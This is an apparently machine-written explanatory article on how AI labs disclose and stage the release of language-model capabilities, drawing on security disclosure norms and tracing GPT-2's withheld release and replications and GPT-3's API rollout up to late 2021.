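# Advance notice of language-model capabilities: how AI labs disclose them and whether labs and educators should anticipate public release

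## How language models are built and released, and where responsible disclosure comes from

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that build these models usually learn what a new one can do weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. Before release, they decide whom to tell, how much to say and who may try the model early. Schools, software makers and governments, in turn, decide whether to prepare for a model that the public does not yet have. OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, drew wide attention to these decisions in 2019, when it announced GPT-2 and held back the full version for nine months. It described this approach as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program have long warned its maker before warning everyone else.

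### From predicting words to answering questions

Training starts from a very large collection of text, which the developer cuts into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one hundredth. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. The model learns the rules of grammar and arithmetic, which nobody programs in, to the extent that they help with prediction. For example, multiplying is a good way to predict what comes after "17 × 3 =".

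Developers found that the average penalty falls along a fairly smooth curve as they increase the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power. Particular skills can improve less smoothly. For example, a model may get almost every long sum wrong while a larger one built the same way gets most of them right. So a developer can have a good idea of how well its next model will predict text, but it still has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

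This training produces a base model, which only continues text. If given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because many documents are lists of questions. People got good results from base models by writing the beginning of a document so that the answer they wanted would come next, such as three solved problems followed by an unsolved one.

Fine-tuning changes how an existing model behaves by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. When developers use examples, people write requests with good replies, and next-token training continues on those. When developers use ratings, the model produces several replies to the same request and people mark which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model to predict these preferences and adjusts the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Fine-tuning takes relatively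 little data and computing power compared with the original training, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release*.

The change can look enormous to an onlooker, because anyone can now get a plain answer to a plain question, which previously took skill at writing prompts. A chat window widens the audience further, and Solaiman and colleagues credit easy interfaces with bringing in people who have no technical background. Much of what the public sees as a new ability may therefore have been in the base model already. But fine-tuning does more than make existing abilities easier to use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) increasingly attributes improvements to refinement after the main training run, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the German news outlet Heise. How much of an adapted model's skill an outsider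 could have foreseen from its base has to be judged separately for each model.

### Forms of release

A developer can release a model to varying degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered the options from fully closed to fully open and argued that each step towards openness makes outside research easier and control harder. The forms of release below follow the same order but are divided slightly differently. Solaiman counts a model known only from a paper or from samples as fully closed, because nobody outside the developer can use it.

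| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description and test scores | Nothing about how readers use the ideas | Nothing already published |
| Samples | Outputs that the developer picked | Nothing about how readers use them | Nothing already published |
| Restricted access | Use of the model, for chosen organisations or vetted users | Requests and accounts, if the model stays on its computers | Any user's access |
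| API | A paid or permitted connection from their own software to a model on the developer's computers | Requests, accounts and volume of use | Access, single functions or the whole model |
| Public product | A website or app open to almost anyone | Conversations and accounts, in far greater numbers | Accounts, features or the whole product |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Little or nothing | In practice nothing |

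The papers and samples at the top are forms of capability disclosure, because people can learn from them what a model can do, whether or not they can use it. They are weak evidence on their own, since the developer chooses what to show. Solaiman describes image generators whose makers published only pictures of animals or human silhouettes, so nobody could judge the systems' biases from the pictures.

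The largest difference between adjacent rows in the table is between the last row and the one above it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains this by noting that a model is both information, a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file. It can then set rules for use, watch for breaches and remove an ability that turns out to be harmful. None of this works once the developer releases the file, because it cannot take the file back and recipients can pass it on. Releasing an incomplete version does not provide a middle option. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text from it or found substitute code online and could use the full model.

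Restricting access works much better for a hosted model than for one distributed as a file. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later, according to Solaiman. Hosted services also leak in other ways. Users share passwords and screens, and outsiders worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by querying them through the API. Not everyone who is allowed to download a model can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, cost at least about $200,000. That cost limits who can use the model, but it does not let Meta see what they do with it.

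Unlike the rows of the table, staged release describes a schedule, in which developers release smaller or more restricted versions first and stronger ones later, with time to study each. GPT-2 was released as four sets of weights of increasing size. *Staged release*, an undated forum post, says the term has become vaguer since developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, and can now mean releasing a weaker version first, giving access to a few users first, or releasing the full model with functions such as fine-tuning switched off. The post also doubts that staging adds much when a new model barely improves on those already public, or when a lab tests and monitors well, though its author did not think any lab did all of that very well. Guidance for developers treats staged release as standard practice. For example, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management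 Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, list structured access or staged release among their controls for reducing risk.

In every form of release so far, the developer decides who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes Solaiman's and Shevlane's schemes for this and proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access. Shevlane had already noted, however, that governments could regulate decisions about access or that other bodies could make them.

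### Disclosure in computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of first telling those who can fix the flaw, then publishing it after a set time. Christey and Wysopal (2002) made an early attempt to write down the procedure in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, a draft for the body that sets internet standards. They used "responsible" to mean that the process was formal and repeatable. The draft expired without becoming a standard, but its steps are recognisable in current practice.

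The finder of a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes the product. The vendor reproduces the problem, locates its cause and writes a patch, which the finder or others may test. The parties then publish the flaw and the patch together, and users install the patch. If the vendor does not answer, or if many firms ship the same faulty component, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, can step in. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, reduces the process to two questions that each participant keeps asking: what to do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when.

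People in this field have long disagreed over who should set the date of publication. Some members of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in software from Google and other companies, had left the date to vendors for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team therefore adopted a 90-day deadline, after which it published whether or not a patch existed. By July 2025 it had published 95 flaws without a patch and counted 95.5 per cent of its reports as fixed under the deadline. Critics objected that publishing an unfixed flaw helps criminals. The team replied that turning one of its reports into a working attack took skill and labour, and that anyone with enough of both could find flaws unaided.

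From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave users time to install patches. If the vendor met the deadline, details came out 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. In July 2025 the team added a much earlier notice. Within about a week of each private report, it would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The notice was for firms that have to build another company's patch into their own products. A phone maker, for example, may depend on a chip maker's patch, and can plan the work of adding it once it knows the patch is on the way.

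Language models have since led Project Zero to change its timetable. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they had been fixed, and that this deadline would fall to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028. Silvanovich argues that attackers with language models find the same flaws sooner and can work backwards from a patch to an attack almost at once, so the extra 30 days only gave a false sense of secrecy. This removes much of the team's older defence, which relied on attacks being laborious. The deadline shortens in steps partly because vendors feared that a sudden cut would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time.

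Three days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses them to look for flaws, published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports from 1 January 2027, it cut its own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. It gave the same reason, that models can increasingly find the same bugs as one another. The two organisations differ over how long to withhold full technical details after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, a delay that Silvanovich considers no longer meaningful.

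### From flaws to capabilities

OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered this borrowing risky. They argue that whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, whether a good defence exists, and how easily that defence can be spread. These conditions favour disclosing software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and the internet delivers it. Conditions are less favourable in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

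A new ability in a language model often resembles the locks, because the weakness it exposes has no simple patch. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which people have good reasons to keep. Teachers also have good reasons to set essays as homework. A teacher who learns that a model can write a passable essay has nothing to install and no vendor to notify, so each school has to change what it sets, how it marks and what it allows. Software that recognises machine-written text could help, but Shevlane and Dafoe noted that people can run generated text past the detector first and keep only what gets through.

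Language-model developers and software vendors also have different interests. No vendor wants a vulnerability in its product, and an outsider who finds one can push the vendor to remove it by setting a deadline. With a language model, the ability to write essays is what customers pay for. The developer finds the capability, profits from releasing it and is the only party that can withhold it, and it faces no 90-day deadline from an outsider. Early notice can help teachers adapt, but it does not lead the developer to remove the capability.

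Replication also matters, because withholding a model has no further effect once another group builds one of similar ability. The close counterpart in computer security is someone else rediscovering the same flaw. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its updated edition of November 2025, put models with downloadable weights less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Some researchers conclude that holding back is pointless, since somebody else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. That is a fair ethical reply, but it doesn't give schools any more time if the field decides otherwise.

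The analogy is strongest when the capability is finding software flaws, because vendors can then write patches. One example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave software defenders early use of a powerful model in 2026. Project Zero's week-one notice also applies quite well to people who cannot patch anything. They learn that something is coming, and roughly when, without anyone being given the means of attack.

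### Lead time and preparation time

The value of a warning depends on lead time and preparation time. Lead time is the time between a group's first usable notice of a capability and the point when that capability becomes widely available to the public. A hint that names no ability and no likely date is barely usable, because a teacher can plan very little around it. Preparation time is the time the group needs to change its software, rules, courses or examinations. If lead time is shorter than preparation time, the group will be late even if it starts work the day it receives notice.

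Software vendors normally get 90 days' notice before the details of a flaw are published, and Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the running list of its reports, shows how long each fix took. In 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in 8 days, and Samsung fixed one in its audio software in 64. Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took 101 days to fix one of its flaws and missed the deadline. Schools have no such list, and their preparation times probably vary more. A teacher can rewrite a rule about permitted tools in an afternoon, but an examination board that wants to replace coursework may have to wait until pupils already on the course have finished it.

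Lead time also differs between groups for the same model. A company with restricted access may have months, while a teacher who first hears of the model on the day of its release has none. Four questions therefore apply to every case from GPT-2 onwards: who knew of the capability, how early they knew, what they could do with the time, and what they did. Judging the fourth fairly requires answering the third, because a school that did nothing with two years' notice and a school that had no notice look equally unprepared on release day.

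## GPT-2 in 2019: a model announced and then withheld for nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a base model, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in coherent prose. One published sample was a nine-paragraph news story about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model, estimated that only about half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did poorly on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

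### Inside OpenAI before the announcement

OpenAI's staff had been experimenting with GPT-2 since 2018. Shevlane interviewed several of them for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI researchers publish. A senior member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were worth worrying about. Some advised against releasing the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The model improved with training, and around the turn of the year Cameron used it to write false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, then posted them to colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

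OpenAI also had two motives less related to GPT-2's own capabilities. Staff expected later models to be more dangerous and thought the field should start changing its publishing habits before then, so Cameron called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". They also worried that someone else would publish first. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned generating realistic long articles as an exciting application of a related system, Transformer-XL. Cameron expected Google to release such a model in the ordinary way, and OpenAI wanted to frame the discussion before that happened.

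OpenAI's staff therefore had at least several months' notice of what the model could do. A few journalists tried it shortly before the announcement. Nearly everyone else first heard of it on 14 February 2019.

### The announcement and the four releases

That day OpenAI published a paper, a selection of samples and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training text as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It listed four uses that worried it: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The list did not include coursework, although "AI writing assistants" came first among the benefits OpenAI expected.

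OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in its plan, writing that it was "aware that some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce" the work and publish what they built. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences, but said it was not sure the decision was right.

In February OpenAI set no dates for the larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a policy of staged release and a plan to share the two largest versions privately.

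| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper, chosen samples, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of outputs from all four versions, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, a model contract for sharing |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

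(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI gave four universities and institutes early access to the model for research. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how well software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), which OpenAI updated with the final release, summarises the standard contract. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate,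 so OpenAI could not have shared the model with many groups quickly in this way.

### What researchers learned during the delay

The Cornell partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first tested hand-picked samples, since someone running a disinformation campaign might also select the best output. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. The result made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models in general, but it published the result alongside the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

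Kreps and McCain then tested stories that no person had selected. For each of the three larger versions, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, and 200 people per version each read one story. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total to a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although the researchers expected it would be in a larger survey. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

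OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason for releasing the largest. This reasoning relied on the 774-million version already being public, since the increase would have looked much bigger compared with the May version. The survey also used a single news story about foreign policy, so it gives little idea of how convincing GPT-2 was on other subjects or in other forms, such as a school essay.

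The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four extremist ideologies. The resulting models used the vocabulary of each ideology and produced text mostly consistent with it, though the text sometimes confused the sides of an argument. The researchers generated only about 50 longer outputs per model, enough to show that such fine-tuning was feasible but not that the text would persuade anyone. They also tested an existing detector, GROVER, which missed most of the fine-tuned text. But it almost never mislabelled human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

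OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. On a test with equal numbers of human and GPT-2 passages, it classified about 95 per cent correctly. That accuracy is too low when people wrote most of the text being checked. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so people would have written about five out of six flagged posts. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. At 99.9 per cent, the detector would wrongly flag about ten human posts in the same 10,000.

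The 95 per cent figure depended on favourable conditions. Text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most likely differs from text generated from a wider range, and detectors trained on one kind could do little better than guess on the other. Short passages and text from fine-tuned models were also harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended also looking at evidence outside the text, such as how long somebody took to write it, and gave education as an example of where this might matter. Teachers could barely have used this as notice, because it appeared in a technical report and gave no date.

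OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly soon after the announcement, and concluded that press attention had prompted the discussion. Those involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Such monitoring can reveal amateurs, but a government or a careful criminal group would not plan its work on an open forum. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

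Later events showed that OpenAI had predicted the kind of misuse more accurately than its urgency. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its later, much stronger models, and that none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so. Detection of machine-generated text remained unreliable. OpenAI launched another public detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July for low accuracy. By then, schools had begun using such tools on pupils' work.

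*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark thinks people who understand the technology may well foresee what will happen but are poor at judging when it will happen and how serious it will be, so basing policy on their forecasts is dangerous. In a longer extract in *gpt2 five years on*, he expresses doubts about licensing AI developers, a position that also suits Anthropic. He still supports one recommendation from the announcement, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they spread.

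### Publicity, open research and publication norms

Most academic specialists in language processing reacted badly. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, summarised their complaints that the work was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, agreed that the method was mainly a larger version of an earlier one, but every layperson Howard had spoken to was stunned by the results. Howard had been warning about misuse of language models for some time, and found that people outside the field took the warning seriously only once they could see what a model wrote.

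Shevlane explains why the charge of publicity-seeking was hard to avoid. A lab that withholds a model has to argue that the model can do something both risky and new. Researchers earn credit for novelty, so they heard the warning about GPT-2 as a boast, and it sounded worse because progress in the field usually comes in small steps. One researcher joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points. The interviews do suggest that OpenAI wanted attention, at least for the idea that labs should sometimes hold back. They do not show that the concern about misuse was insincere, though the people interviewed had reason to present their own decision favourably.

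EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, objected to how OpenAI handled the release. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before academics could, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Outside researchers had only a list of possible harms and could not check how likely any of them was. EFF also feared that other companies would take the decision as permission to publish less. Google had released BERT, an earlier language model, in full only months before, and much research had built on it. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to stop using the phrase "responsible disclosure", since no vendor could fix the problem and OpenAI had set no date for publication. OpenAI partly addressed these objections by giving four institutions access and later releasing the full model, but most researchers had to wait until November unless they built their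 own.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays for and against OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. One argued that OpenAI should release everything. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that research can continue sustainably only if labs consider how people will use what they release.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, thought the argument about GPT-2 mattered less than the lack of any agreed way to settle such arguments. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) proposed that researchers weigh who might be harmed, how severe and lasting the harm would be, whether there would be time to prepare, and what would be lost by not publishing. Release is irreversible, which favours waiting, but Crootof warned that applying this principle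 strictly would also stop useful work.

Crootof also addressed the objection that labs would use safety as a pretext for keeping commercial secrets. A lab can describe what a system does and explain why it is withholding the system, and outsiders can then criticise bad reasons. In February 2019 this check was weak, because outsiders had only a much smaller model and samples that OpenAI had chosen. It became stronger as partners published results and other groups built their own models.

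Several groups followed OpenAI's example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the large version of GROVER, which could both write and detect fake news. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator comparable in size to the models already public. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI and other AI companies, discussed publication norms with OpenAI in March 2019 and began a formal project in June. Its research director, Peter Eckersley, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release "was a useful experiment". In 2021 the project led to six recommendations for researchers, research leaders and academic conferences. By 2024 the Partnership was also publishing guidance on reducing the risks of models with downloadable weights, which Solaiman and colleagues cite in *Beyond Release*. None of this bound any developer,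 and OpenAI itself switched methods for its next model, GPT-3, which it offered through an API.

### How long the model stayed out of reach

Howard estimated on the day after the announcement that copying GPT-2 would take at least a couple of months. Training it in one month would need about 80 graphics processors, which cost roughly $50,000 to rent, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors for about $20,000 instead. Without taking a side, Howard welcomed the couple of months as time to prepare but doubted that the price would stop the people who worried him most, such as a foreign government trying to influence an election, though it would stop small organisations that wanted to understand the model or defend against it.

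By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that said they had replicated GPT-2, although none had released a full-size version. OpenAI had not known in February how close these groups were, and it found the conversations awkward because they concerned other organisations' unpublished work.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a full-sized replication of GPT-2 in early June, less than four months after OpenAI's announcement. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. The cost was this low because a Google research programme supplied the main computing power free. Leahy promised to publish the model on 1 July, 137 days after OpenAI's announcement, unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

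OpenAI's staff spent about an hour talking to Leahy, who remained unconvinced. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then argued that someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy withheld his model for that reason.

It was also much weaker than OpenAI's, as Leahy's *Addendum* acknowledged. The usual measure, perplexity, is calculated from the average penalty used in training and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. Leahy thought his model no more dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which had been public since February. So the decision did little to keep a capability from the public, though it showed that someone with no ties to OpenAI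 would cooperate.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their model, OpenGPT-2. It came out in late August, about 190 days after the announcement and soon after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 at cloud prices, close to Howard's estimate. Google had again provided the computing power. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code that GROVER's developers had published, rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and got perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests.

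They reasoned that many others could do the same, so withholding the model gave little protection, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's detection research partly contradicts this. RoBERTa, which cannot readily write text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of similar size. Training it required examples of GPT-2's output, and OpenAI had published many in May. But testing detectors against fine-tuned versions of the largest model required its weights, as the Middlebury study had shown for fine-tuning in general.

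OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, 264 days after announcing it. For roughly the last 75 of those days, anyone could download a model of the same size and similar ability from Brown. People who could run a model but not train one therefore waited closer to six months than nine. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of staged release. The cost of training kept falling. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 a programmer could train the smallest version for $20.

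### Whom withholding delays

These dates show how long GPT-2 was unavailable to the public, but some groups waited much longer than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this difference. It divides people into sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic adversaries, who misuse whatever is easy to get; and a large, scattered population of defenders. When a lab restricts access, defenders and sophisticated adversaries look for a substitute, which they may build, steal or get from another developer.

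Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. With the illustrative starting values, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43. Whenever adversaries have the higher rate, they have the capability for longer than defenders do under restriction. Release can still be the worse choice, because it is irreversible and because opportunistic attackers with no other source gain almost its full benefit.

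A lab may also give chosen defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. This gives them a real head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete that work at a rate μ and the early-access period lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and early access lasts one year. The chance that defenders finish before adversaries, with no time limit, is 0.5 divided by 4.5, or 11.1 per cent. The chance that at least one side finishes within the year is 98.9 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 11.0 per cent. Extending the period beyond a year would help very little, because adversaries have usually found a substitute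 by then.

Commey did not fit these rates to any real release. The paper compares four policies, from permanent restriction to release with minimal safeguards, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy is best in some combinations, but how often depends considerably on the range of values allowed. Commey's model therefore helps identify what a lab would need to measure, but it cannot show whether OpenAI was right. It also treats each group's search as independent. In 2019 the searches were connected, because the Brown students used GROVER's code and every group learned at once from OpenAI's announcement that a larger model of the same kind would work.

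Withholding GPT-2 was least effective against organisations with skilled staff and $50,000 to $100,000, including any interested state. It held back amateurs much more, along with academics and small organisations that lacked the money. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the amateurs discussing misuse had little ability to carry it out. Much of the defenders' difficulty was that they had few measures to put in place. The best detector was too inaccurate to use alone, and the other measures OpenAI recommended, such as public education and human judgement, had no completion date. A school that took the February announcement seriously could have begun discussing written homework, but neither OpenAI nor its partners had tested the model on homework.

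## GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022: public evidence that few educators acted on

On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), a paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper included "fraudulent academic essay writing" in a list of worrying uses with spam and phishing, whereas OpenAI's 2019 list had left out coursework. ChatGPT made the problem familiar to most teachers two and a half years later.

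### What the paper disclosed

The paper's main finding was that GPT-3 could learn many tasks from the prompt alone, which usually contained between 10 and 100 solved examples. The researchers tested eight sizes of the model, so readers could see which abilities came with scale. The largest got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10 per cent. On 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the average applicant.

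Brown and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise generated news. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had each version write articles of about 200 words. A program selected the articles, so nobody could pick out the best ones. About 80 Americans per version then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 86 per cent of the time for a deliberately bad model, 76 per cent for the smallest normal version and 52 per cent for the full GPT-3, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were also right 52 per cent of the time for articles of about 500 words.

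A year later, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reported that untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's writing from human writing in three kinds of text. Its researchers tried three ways of training the readers, but none significantly improved accuracy across all three kinds of text. Teachers have some advantages over these readers, since they know how a pupil usually writes and can look up a cited book, but a teacher marking thirty essays in 2020 was not checking for machine-written text.

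The paper's section on misuse mentioned essays but did not discuss them further. OpenAI had continued the forum monitoring it began with GPT-2 and had consulted analysts who track state-backed groups. It concluded that the forum users posed no immediate threat and that language models might not yet be worth much investment to the state-backed groups. Neither source would have revealed much about students, who don't need to organise on a fraud forum to submit a generated essay. Teachers could learn from the paper that GPT-3's prose could pass as human and that essays were a likely misuse, but OpenAI had not tested what mark such an essay would get.

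### Why OpenAI chose an API

On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, OpenAI opened an API to selected applicants. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described it as a free two-month private beta, but the waiting list lasted 525 days.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations other than big companies could run such large models themselves, and an API would let smaller firms use them. OpenAI could also cut off harmful users. It had released GPT-2's weights seven months earlier, but now said that broadening access over time felt "inherently safer". Both the commercial and safety reasons favoured an API, so the decision alone does not show which mattered more.

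Customers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI considered who would use it and how open-ended it was, since a tool that writes anything on request is easier to misuse than one confined to a narrow task. This gave OpenAI some control over spam and harassment, which it could recognise from a customer's requests or volume of use. Coursework is much harder to recognise, because a request for 800 words on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether it comes from a student or a textbook writer. OpenAI's list of prohibited content, published in November 2021, had nine categories, including malware, political campaigning and "deception", but none mentioned academic work.

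Few people outside the technology industry could try the model in 2020. On 22 September, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft and reported that the API had received tens of thousands of applications. A separate programme for academics also received tens of thousands of applications, but OpenAI admitted very few applicants and gave priority to research on fairness and representation. Quizlet, which makes study aids, was among the first businesses with access, so a company that sold to students could examine the model long before most of their teachers could.

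People without access to GPT-3 saw demonstrations of it. In July 2020, developers with access posted videos of the model turning plain descriptions into working web pages, and the videos spread quickly on Twitter. Liam Porr, a student in California, got access through a friend in the technology industry and started a blog of self-help posts written by GPT-3, according to Tech & Learning's *AI Writing Programs Are Getting Better. Is That a Good Thing?* He chose self-help because the model was good at motivational language. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In September, the Guardian ran an opinion article that its editors had assembled from the best parts of eight GPT-3 drafts.

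These demonstrations showed what GPT-3 could do at its best but gave little indication of how often it did so, because viewers did not see the failed attempts and mostly could not try the model themselves. In Voicebot's *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, said that everyone had wanted to try it that summer and that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it". Awan thought OpenAI deserved praise for this.

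OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. From then on, anyone in a supported country could open an account and use the Playground, a web page where the user types some text and the model continues it.

### How long before others caught up

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the meeting in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, without naming who said what. Several participants pointed out that OpenAI would not keep its lead forever. They suggested a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results, and many agreed that leading developers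 should use that time to set norms for the field.

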